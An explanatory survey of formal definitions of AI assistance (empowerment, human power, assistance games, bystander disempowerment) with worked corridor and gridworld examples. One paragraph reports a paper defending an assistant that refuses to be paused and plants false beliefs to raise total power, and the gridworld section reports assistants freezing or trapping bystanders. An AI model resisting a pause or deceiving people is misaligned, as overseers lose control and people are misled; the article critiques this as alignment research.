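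Voting theorists have studied the same problem for decades. They call a rule *straightforward* if every voter has a best vote that doesn't depend on how the others vote. Fickinger and colleagues treat each demonstration as a vote and the assistant's behaviour as the result, then apply a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If people care little about the demonstration itself, a rule without randomness can be straightforward only if it allows just two results or lets one person decide. A straightforward rule that uses randomness can only pick by lottery among similarly limited rules.

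### When pretending costs too much

Casting a vote has no consequence in itself, but someone who demonstrates a choice they dislike has to live with it at least once. Fickinger and colleagues study this with a *bandit*, a choice among several options (or "arms", after slot machines) that each give a reward. Each person knows what each arm is worth to them. They take turns controlling the robot and receive the rewards of the arms they pull. The robot sees only which arms they choose. It then pulls one arm for everyone, for instance the one most people seem to favour.

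Suppose three people each name a favourite among three arms, and a robot pulls the arm with the most votes, choosing at random if there is a tie. The arms are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the first person, and the other two people favour the second and third arms. If the first person answers honestly, the vote is tied and she gets 1/3 on average. She does better by naming the second arm, which then wins and gives her 0.4. But if each person also has to pull the arm they name, and that pull counts as much as the robot's, she gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by being honest and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by pretending.

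Someone who values the arms at 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 would still do better by pretending. According to the follow-up, requiring a demonstration cuts the share of possible preferences that can make pretending worthwhile from 1/3 to 1/9. (The first paper gives the reduction as 1/9, but it should be 2/9.)

More pulls make pretending less attractive. If the robot takes each person's favourite to be the arm they pull most often, a pretender must spend roughly half of their T pulls on a worse arm. Each of these pulls loses at least ε, the gap between their best arm and the next best. They can gain at most C, the highest possible reward, from the robot's single pull. Honesty is therefore the best strategy when T is greater than 2C/ε, which is 20 pulls if C = 1 and ε = 0.1.

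The follow-up gives a more general condition. β is the weight people give to rewards from their own demonstration relative to rewards from the assistant's later behaviour. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, then β > M keeps people truthful under any rule. This bound suits an assistant that acts once, because people have more to gain from pretending when the assistant acts for many steps. In a gridworld experiment, honesty became the best strategy only when β was above 100. People therefore have more reason to be honest when they do most of the work themselves than when a short demonstration determines what an assistant does for years.

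Honest demonstrations may also leave out what the assistant needs to know. Suppose two people value three arms at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle arm has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would ever choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out each person's choice only the first time they make it, so that people work down their lists and reveal their rankings. The robot gives higher-ranked arms higher scores, then chooses partly at random, favoring arms with higher scores. This guarantees at least a certain fraction of the best possible total, but in the example the robot would pick the middle arm only about 30% of the time.

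The same issue arises when developers train a language model on feedback from many people. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes newer work on truthful reporting and concludes that serving people with conflicting preferences is partly a problem of designing incentives.

### Measuring what a bystander loses

An assistant that serves only one person doesn't have to combine different people's preferences, but it can still harm others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so that the rest of the team can't find places to meet. The paper first appeared in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers*. The results below come from the July 2026 version, whose new title fits them better because the assistant that did the most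 damage was not the one maximising empowerment.

The paper measures the harm as a loss of effective empowerment. Let J_B(π) be the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over time with discounting, when the assistant follows policy π. The *bystander disempowerment* caused by the assistant's policy π_A is

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A),

where π_ref is a reference policy for the assistant. If D_B is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. Unlike the side-effect penalties described earlier, this measure depends on whether the bystander's own actions make a difference. A bystander who can reach a room only when someone else happens to carry them there has little control over getting in.

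Suppose a bystander in the corridor example stands in an alcove and has time either to step into the corridor or to stay put. The door to rooms 2, 3 and 4 swings outwards and blocks the alcove when it is open. If both people choose at random among the places they can reach, OPEN ONE gives each of them 1 bit, while OPEN THREE gives the person 2 bits and the bystander 0. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment chooses OPEN THREE. Compared with NOTHING, this reduces the bystander's empowerment by 1 bit.

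### The theorem on trade-off actions

Yang and colleagues call an action a *local trade-off* if, compared with the reference policy, it raises the person's expected future empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, where both numbers are positive. Let H(s) be the set of such actions in state s, and let d(s) be the discounted number of times the assistant visits s. The quantity

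η = Σ_s d(s) · max(π_A(H(s) | s) − π_ref(H(s) | s), 0)

then measures how much more often the assistant chooses trade-off actions than the reference policy would. If the bystander's gains from everything else are at most ε, the theorem states that

η δ_B > ε implies D_B > 0.

An assistant disempowers the bystander if its harmful trades outweigh the good it does elsewhere.

The proof requires a larger ε than this wording suggests. Each δ_B already covers the bystander's whole future, so adding one for every step counts the same loss repeatedly. Suppose the bystander loses 0.1 bits at every step because of the assistant, with γ = 0.9. The total discounted loss is 1 bit, but the expected future loss is also 1 bit at every step. If the assistant makes a trade-off at each step, η is 10, and the product η δ_B is 10 bits, ten times the real loss. The theorem holds only if ε also covers this excess,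 so it is more useful for describing how the harm arises than for predicting it.

### Four hundred small grids

The test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of gridworlds with a person, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The person and the bystander take the shortest path to their goals, and a new goal appears each time they reach one. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on 5 by 5 grids, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities, and trained assistants on two objectives. One was the person's empowerment three steps ahead. Yang and colleagues call the other "goal inference", but according to the appendix this assistant sees the person's goal rather than inferring it.

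The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant that acts at random.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points, and the two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. Under the empowerment objective, an assistant that could move any box did less harm than one that could move only nearby boxes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first assistant had more ways to help the person and so got in the bystander's way less often.

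They also have a hypothesis about the 96%. An assistant that works towards the person's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with it, and freezing the bystander removes the noise. The empowerment assistant estimates the person's empowerment by simulating a bystander who moves at random. This estimate already includes interference, so the assistant has less reason to prevent it. The hypothesis is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, which it could have done, for instance, by simulating a bystander who heads for a goal.

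In other layouts, some assistants that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Others left a bystander shut in a corner, because the goal of the person being assisted never appeared there and moving the box would not have helped that person.

The last case counts as disempowerment only because the reference policy is a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident. An assistant that did nothing would also leave the bystander trapped. In the corridor, OPEN ONE raises the bystander's empowerment by 0.5 bits compared with opening one of the two doors at random, although it does nothing for them. The reference also matters in the bottom row, where a random assistant sometimes freezes the bystander, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless.

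Other choices also affect the percentages. Three agents and several boxes on 25 squares get in each other's way more than people in most buildings do, and the layouts deliberately start the person where boxes can trap them. The paper doesn't specify how large a loss has to be to count. If any loss counts, an assistant that helped and harmed bystanders equally often would score about 50%, so the rates in the top two rows aren't very informative. The estimate of empowerment covers only someone's first action, then assumes everyone, including the assistant, moves at random, so it can detect that a bystander is boxed in but not that the assistant would block their next move. The strongest result is therefore the contrast in the bottom row, where the layouts and abilities were the same and only the objective differed.

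### Rewarding the assistant for both people's control

One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, J_U + J_B, where J_U is the same measure for the person it serves. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that maximised only the empowerment of the person it served disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This rate was much higher than in the main test, so these layouts were probably unusually prone to conflict. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

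Across the 106 layouts, the person's reward fell significantly while the bystander's rose. Yang and colleagues add that the problem does not determine how much weight each party should get, and that an assistant surrounded by strangers may not know what each of them can do.

In the alcove example, the joint objective ranks OPEN ONE and OPEN THREE equally, because OPEN ONE gives 1 + 1 bits and OPEN THREE gives 2 + 0.

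### Adding up power so that low power counts for more

Heitzig and Potham don't want an assistant to concentrate power in a few hands, so their total gives more weight to people who have little. If I_h is the individual power of person h in bits, based on the number of goals within reach, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* defines the population's power as

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h(s)),

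where ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the assistant avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, powers of 2 and 0 bits give −log₂(0.25 + 1), or about −0.32. Powers of 1 and 1 give −log₂(0.5 + 0.5) = 0. The equal split wins, and the assistant chooses OPEN ONE.

Two of the axioms behind this formula concern fairness:

- *Inequality aversion*: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one increases the total, as long as the first person doesn't end up with less than the second.
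- *Limited trade-off*: when two people have equal power, one of them can suffer a loss so large that no gain for the other makes up for it.

The remaining axioms are less controversial or more technical. For example, it doesn't matter who has which amount of power, and shrinking everyone's capabilities by the same factor doesn't change which situation is better. The second axiom leaves three possible shapes for the value of a person's bits: a curve that rises faster and faster, a straight line, or a curve that levels off. Inequality aversion on its own rules out the first two because neither always favours a transfer to the weaker person. Limited trade-off on its own also rules them out because both rise without limit, so a large enough gain could make up for any loss. The technical axiom has the same gap as in the derivation for one person.

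How well the formula protects someone depends on ξ. The paper proves that if one person loses their only bit of power, gains to others cannot make up for it, however large, as long as at most 2^ξ − 1 people gain and each started with 1 bit. With ξ = 1, one other person's gain can never outweigh the loss, but two others' gains can if each rises above 2 bits. Protecting one person against a million others requires a ξ of about 20, and the least powerful people then determine almost the whole total.

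Even with this formula, an unequal split is sometimes best. If two people each get half of something that is useful only whole, neither gains any power, so the assistant does better to give all of it to one of them. When power grows steadily with resources, as it might with money, the assistant divides them equally.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* first combines people's power at each moment, then combines the moments. Suppose one person always has 2 bits of power and another always has 0. The total is the same as if they swapped places at every step, so the assistant has no reason to prefer taking turns. An appendix describes a version that combines each person's power over their lifetime first, which favours taking turns when ξ is above 1. The paper gives mostly practical reasons for its own order, such as being able to track humanity's present power.

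More strangely, adding anyone who is not all-powerful must lower the total, because one axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person leave it unchanged. If a third person with 1 bit joins two others who have 1 bit each, the total falls from 0 to −0.58, although nobody has lost any power. According to the paper, questions of population ethics can be expected to arise in very large settings, but this one arises with three people.

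### Who chooses the weights

One objection is that these weights are moral choices, which the designer can't derive from mathematics. Someone who thinks a bit of power is worth the same to everyone would call the two doors equally good, while someone who cares only about the worst-off person would use a very large ξ. The formula also gives the assistant's owner no more weight than a stranger in an alcove, which many owners would object to.

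Heitzig and Potham largely accept the point. They call ξ and the other settings normative parameters, and they acknowledge that the degree of inequality aversion may seem extreme. They answer that *minimal individual rights* can justify it, because everyone should keep some control over their own life, whatever others would gain by taking it away. This is a good reason to protect a person's last bit of power, but under the formula, enough gains for enough other people can still outweigh its loss. A rule that forbids the assistant from taking away anyone's last choice would express such a right more directly.

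*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also notes that the assistant may shift power from some people to others, or give people false beliefs about each other when accurate ones would lead to a worse result for everyone. The paper defends this behavior, like the assistant's refusal to be paused, on the grounds that it increases total power. This defense is weak because it relies on the measure whose weights are in dispute. For false beliefs, the paper also proposes a practical remedy, which is to penalize the gap between what people expect of each other and what the assistant predicts they will do.

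## How the definitions are related and where they disagree

An assistance game and average attainable utility can share one formula. Let V_g(a) be the most that a person with goal g can achieve after the assistant takes action a. Both definitions can then score the action by

Σ_g w_g · V_g(a),

and they differ only in the weights. If each weight w_g is the assistant's belief in goal g, the sum is the expected reward in an assistance game where the assistant makes one decision and the person acts optimally afterwards. If all the weights are equal, the sum is the goal-agnostic average.

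In the corridor, the person's first step left gives room 1 a probability of 0.7. Suppose the assistant can't ask. With the belief as weights, OPEN ONE scores 0.7 and OPEN THREE 0.3. Equal weights give 0.25 and 0.75. If a designer mixes the two, with a share m for the equal weights and the rest for the belief, the scores are

OPEN ONE: 0.7 − 0.45m
OPEN THREE: 0.3 + 0.45m

They cross at m = 4/9. Above that, the assistant chooses OPEN THREE despite the step left.

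An assistant that gives every goal equal weight can still respond to what the person does. Suppose it uses the weights once, before the person moves, to choose a rule for the whole episode. The rule "open the door the person steps towards" opens the right door seven times in eight for every goal, so it averages 0.875, while always opening the larger door averages 0.75. The assistant would choose the first rule, and would in effect be playing an assistance game with a uniform prior. It ignores the steps only if it goes back to equal weights after each one, and it then does worse by its own measure.

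Empowerment, human power and average attainable utility rank situations identically if each action has only one possible outcome, every outcome counts as one goal and the person makes no mistakes. Under these conditions, someone who can reach k of N outcomes has log₂ k bits of empowerment, log₂ k bits of human power and an average attainable utility of k/N.

Empowerment and average attainable utility can still disagree about time. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines an agent's power as its average optimal value over many reward functions, which is close to average attainable utility, and shows cases where empowerment gives counterintuitive results about control over the future. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon. For example, if one door leads to four rooms a step away and another leads to a hall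 with eight rooms a step beyond it, empowerment one step ahead is 2 bits for the first door and 0 for the second. Two steps ahead, it is 2 bits for the first and 3 for the second. For average attainable utility, the comparison is between 4γ and 8γ², where γ is the discount factor, so the second door scores higher whenever γ is above 0.5. The designer still has to choose γ, but most models of the task already contain it. This is a good reason for an assistant like *AvE* to estimate people's average ability to achieve goals instead of their empowerment.

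### What effective empowerment guarantees about reward

Effective empowerment contains no reward, so it isn't obvious that raising it helps anyone get what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a theorem that connects the two:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J.

E is effective empowerment, β is how sharply the person favours better actions, e is about 2.718, and J is the person's expected reward, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. J lies between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that:

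- the person is Boltzmann-rational and responds to how the assistant actually behaves;
- rewards are spread uniformly over the states, so that no state tends to be worth more than another;
- every state is reachable;
- γ is close enough to 1, which means a long horizon.

Rearranged, the theorem gives a lower bound of (e/β)√E on the average reward. If E is 0.04, the bound is about 0.11 when β is 5 and about 0.01 when β is 50, so the guarantee gets weaker as the person gets more rational.

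A higher floor doesn't guarantee a higher average reward, either. With β = 5, E could rise from 0.04 to 0.09 while the average reward fell from 0.5 to 0.3, without violating the theorem. A high J also doesn't guarantee any one person a high reward, because J is an average over reward functions. OPEN THREE has an average reward of 0.75 in the corridor, but someone who wants room 1 gets 0. The uniform distribution also makes the theorem hard to apply to real people, who care a lot about a few states and little about most. The paper says that other distributions would need a correction term.

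The printed proof also has a gap. One lemma shows that a choice among options worth between 0 and 1 can carry at most (β/e)² nats of information about the reward function (one bit is 0.693 nats). The next lemma multiplies β/e by the expected reward before squaring, which gives a tighter limit that the first lemma doesn't justify. Suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the good one, and β is 1. The person presses the good button 73% of the time, so their choice carries 0.111 nats of information about which button is good, but the tighter limit allows only 0.072. This example shows that the proof needs another argument at that step. It doesn't refute the theorem, because it involves a single choice and the theorem concerns long horizons.

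### From human power to empowerment

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves an inequality between human power and channel capacity for a person who makes a single choice. If each outcome is one goal, ζ is 1 and the person is fully rational, their power is at least as large as their empowerment. For a larger ζ, power is at least

max [ I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A) ],

which is empowerment with a penalty for outcomes that remain uncertain once the person has acted.

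The inequality can fail when people make mistakes. Someone with four options, each certain to lead to a different outcome, has 2 bits of empowerment however badly they choose. With β = 1, they pick the option they want only 48% of the time, and their power is 0.93 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put another quantity between the two measures. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between a person's goal and everything that then happens, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. The argument starts with an observer who sees which goal the person attained and guesses that this was the one they wanted. If people usually succeed, the guess is usually right, so high power guarantees a certain amount of revelation. In the other direction, a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so revelation can't exceed the information those actions carry, and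 that can't exceed empowerment:

floor set by power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actions ≤ empowerment.

The floor assumes that goals are equally likely and don't overlap. None of the inequalities holds in reverse, and the board of useless switches and the swapped interface are counterexamples. So an assistant that raises people's power also raises the guaranteed minimum of the other quantities, but raising their empowerment gives no guarantee about whether they attain their goals.

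For overlapping goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor, which a company could estimate from its usage records. It needs to know how often people get what they wanted and how many of the listed goals a typical session satisfies, intended or not. With ten goals, two satisfied per session and a success rate of 80%, compared with 20% by chance, the floor on revelation is 1.2 bits. The company would also have to check that people succeed more often than chance, because a system that always withheld the goal people wanted and satisfied five others would still have a floor of 1 bit.

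### Two states that the measures rank differently

Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and each is somebody's goal. In state A, the person can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty and can't reach the other two. In state B, they have four actions, each of which leads to a different outcome with probability 0.6 and to each of the other three with probability 0.4/3.

| Measure | State A | State B |
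|---|---|---|
| Average attainability | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Human power, ζ = 1 | 1 bit | 1.26 bits |
| Human power, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Floor on goal revelation | 0.21 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.50 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.40 bits |

(Human power here leaves out the rule that the current state must count as a goal, and goal revelation assumes that people whose goal is out of reach choose at random.)

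Average attainability is higher in B, and empowerment is higher in A. They differ because channel capacity measures what a sender can achieve over many uses of a channel with an error-correcting code. In state A, each use transmits one bit perfectly, while B's four signals are so unreliable that most of what they could carry is used to correct errors. A person who gets one attempt can't use such a code. If their goal is equally likely to be any of the four, they succeed 60% of the time in B and 50% in A, so B is better for them.

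Someone who already knows that their goal is one of the two certain outcomes should prefer A, and a designer may also value reliability because people can plan around a certain outcome. Human power makes this choice explicit through ζ. It ranks B higher when ζ is below about 1.36 and A higher when ζ is above that, so at the recommended value of 2 it agrees with empowerment.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also found such disagreements in 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each, with eight actions and five outcomes per state. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. The disagreements were mostly mild, since the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than 96% of the others on average. But every outcome in these environments was a goal, so there could be no useless switches,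 and agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

### When the person wants fewer options

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay by Jacob Cannell, makes a much bolder claim than any of the theorems. Cannell argues that nearly every long-term goal requires knowledge, health, wealth or influence first, so an AI that gives people these things helps them whatever they turn out to want. Such an AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values, and it couldn't lock in a mistaken one. Cannell also answers Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone maximises it. He argues that the best plans for most reasonable goals converge over a long enough horizon, and that empowerment estimates the plan they converge on.

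Plans for different goals converge at the start. Someone who wants to build a hospital and someone who wants to build a concert hall both begin by raising money. Their plans diverge when they spend the money, which an assistant that maximises empowerment has no reason to let them do. A comment on the essay makes this objection and adds that the values furthest from empowerment determine what kind of future people get.

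*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives having a child as an example of this sort of decision, and a protester's decision to tie herself to a tree is another. A longer horizon helps in some cases. The copilot that hovered in *Lunar Lander* would have to land if fuel were limited and a crash left no options, because landing would then keep more options open. A longer horizon doesn't help with the decision to have a child, because the parents may never get back the options they give up and don't mind losing them.

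A measure of options can assign value to the ability to commit, though, if it counts whole histories. Suppose a person can either lock themselves in room 1 for good or stay free and end up in one of four places. The lock raises the number of possible histories from four (2 bits) to five (2.32 bits), so an assistant that scores histories at the start would provide it. But if the assistant recalculates after the person has chosen, being locked in scores 0 bits and being free scores 2, so it has a reason to talk them out of using the lock it gave them. This is the same fault as going back to equal weights after every step.

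Goal inference handles the case more naturally, because the wish to be locked in is just another goal. But the assistant may mistake a passing mood for a lasting goal and help with something the person can't undo. A reasonable assistant would require more evidence before helping to remove options than before helping to add them. An assistance game can produce this behaviour if its model includes later regret.

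Commenters on Cannell's essay also question whether anyone could give an AI this objective. One separates three claims: that an advanced AI will have a robust concept of empowerment, that training can make it want people to be empowered, and that the result would be good. He doubts the first because he has no idea how he would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and he suggests writing down a formula now and training on many worked examples. Cannell replies that designers would build empowerment in as the core objective, so the AI wouldn't need to learn the concept on its own. Both approaches require someone to choose the formula, and states A and B show that the choice matters.

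The same commenter asks how the measure would distinguish between giving a person resources and brainwashing them into wanting power. Cannell answers that an AI more capable than people would do better to earn the wealth for them. This gives the AI a reason not to brainwash people, but the measure still doesn't count brainwashing as a harm.

### When the person makes mistakes

The definitions treat human error differently. Empowerment and attainable utility do not account for it, though Cannell suggests that a measure of empowerment should probably cover only the states people are likely to be able to reach.

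Human power, unlike empowerment, takes a person's mistakes into account, and this can change what the assistant does. Suppose a toddler can get to three rooms upstairs and one downstairs, and closing a gate on the stairs would cut off the room downstairs. Assuming perfect behaviour, the toddler has 2 bits of empowerment with the gate open and 1.58 with it closed, so an assistant that maximises empowerment leaves it open. Now suppose that with the gate open, the toddler falls down the stairs 30% of the time, whichever room they head for. Their capability for each room is then 0.7, and with ζ = 2 they have 0.97 bits of power. With the gate closed they still have 1.58, so an assistant that maximises human power closes it.

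Closing the gate is clearly right for a toddler, but the calculation doesn't include age. The assistant will shut the gate on anyone it expects to fall more than about 13% of the time. If its model of an adult is too pessimistic, the adult needlessly loses access to a room and may never get a chance to show that the model is wrong. To avoid both errors, a designer could fit the gate with a latch that a toddler can't work but a capable person can.

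An assistant that infers goals may interpret a mistake as a wish. If it assumes the toddler plans competently, it may infer from their path that they want to be at the bottom of the stairs. Modelling mistakes reduces the problem, but the designer then has to decide which actions count as mistakes, as they also do when measuring human power.

### When the description contains trivial detail

A measure that counts states counts every difference the model records, whether or not people care about it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. Suppose the corridor's designer adds a lamp to room 1, and the model now records which of 16 settings its dial is on. OPEN ONE lets the person end up in the corridor or in any of 16 versions of room 1, so their empowerment rises from 1 bit to log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. OPEN THREE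 still gives 2 bits, so the assistant switches from OPEN THREE to OPEN ONE, even though nobody cares about the dial.

Average attainable utility has the same weakness if every recorded version of a room becomes a goal. That gives 19 goals, 16 of them in room 1, so OPEN ONE scores 0.84 and OPEN THREE scores 0.16. A belief that started from the same 19 goals would also favour room 1 at first, but after one step to the right its probability for room 1 would fall to 0.43, and the assistant would choose OPEN THREE. Evidence can't correct average attainable utility in this way, because the assistant never updates the weights on the goals.

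The dial doesn't affect effective empowerment if the person leaves it alone. If they turn it at random, each visit to room 1 can add up to 4 bits. The dial doesn't affect human power if the list of goals contains only the five places, but if the list contains every state, OPEN ONE again gets 4.09 bits.

The original definition of empowerment measures the effect of a person's actions on what they perceive, which leads to a similar problem. Cannell's essay mentions that a command that repeats whatever someone types would nearly maximise their empowerment in a world made of text, and that a mirror does much the same in three dimensions. Measuring the effect on states instead removes this loophole, but it doesn't settle which differences between states should count.

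Someone has to decide which goals to include, and that decision depends partly on what people value. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests deriving the list from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. This is sensible, since few people have goals about dials, but the assistant then relies on knowledge of what people in general want, though not of what the particular person it is helping wants. That weakens the claim that goal-agnostic assistance avoids having to learn what people value.

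### What each definition needs and how it fails

The table compares the main definitions. Empower is the method that Ellis and colleagues used to train coding assistants.

| Definition | What it needs to know | How it treats uncertainty about the goal | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Possible goals, a prior and a human model | Updates a belief from what the person does | Confidently pursues the wrong goal |
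| Attainable utility preservation | A list of goals and a default action | Limits change for every listed goal | Prefers doing nothing to helping |
| Average attainable utility | Weighted goals and the best policy for each | Keeps the weights fixed | Ignores evidence about this person |
| Empowerment | How the world works, a horizon and a description of states | Holds no belief | Adds useless control and resists commitments |
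| Effective empowerment | The person's actions and the states that follow | Holds no belief, but depends on how the person behaves | Rewards influence even when the person fails |
| Empower | Text that people wrote and a language model | Leaves unpredictable choices to the person | Takes over predictable choices that matter |
| Human power | Possible goals and a model of how people pursue each | Counts every goal equally | Overestimates what people can do |

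An assistant built on any of these definitions can harm bystanders if it serves only one person. Yang and colleagues showed this for assistants that work towards a person's goal and for assistants that increase the person's empowerment.

### Hybrid proposals

Inference fails when the assistant's belief is wrong, and goal-agnostic measures ignore good evidence, so several proposals combine them. The simplest adds a bonus for options to an ordinary reward, as *AvE* did. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) had already combined reward and empowerment for a single agent with nobody to assist. It is hard to decide how much reward a bit of empowerment is worth. A designer could avoid that decision by maximising expected reward first and using empowerment only to break ties. In the corridor, this rule makes the assistant prefer OPEN ONE to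 CARRY, and it can never make the assistant refuse to land. But it offers no protection when the belief is wrong, because even a slightly higher expected reward overrides empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham suggest using power as a constraint on an assistance game. This would protect someone who already has options, but not the person in the corridor. That person starts with 0 bits and still has 0 after CARRY, so the constraint allows CARRY. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. If an open door is about to lock no matter what the assistant does, every action violates the constraint.

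In their other proposal, the assistant learns and forgets weights for the goals. Forgetting pulls the weights back towards equality, much like a larger m in the mixture at the start of this section. Even if the assistant were certain that the person wanted room 1, OPEN ONE would score 1 − 0.75m and OPEN THREE 0.75m, so with m above 2/3 no amount of evidence could make it open the right door. With m below 2/3, enough evidence always can, and a designer can set how much evidence the assistant needs by choosing m.

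Cannell's hybrid uses learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. This fits his argument that values drift and that plans converge only over long horizons. It would let people spend money on a good meal, which pure empowerment would discourage. But the designer must decide where the short term ends. If the cut-off is too early, the assistant builds up people's resources and options at the expense of other things they want. If it is too late, the assistant depends on the detailed model of values that the proposal was meant to avoid. Having a child falls on both sides of any cut-off, because the parents want it now and it limits their options for decades.
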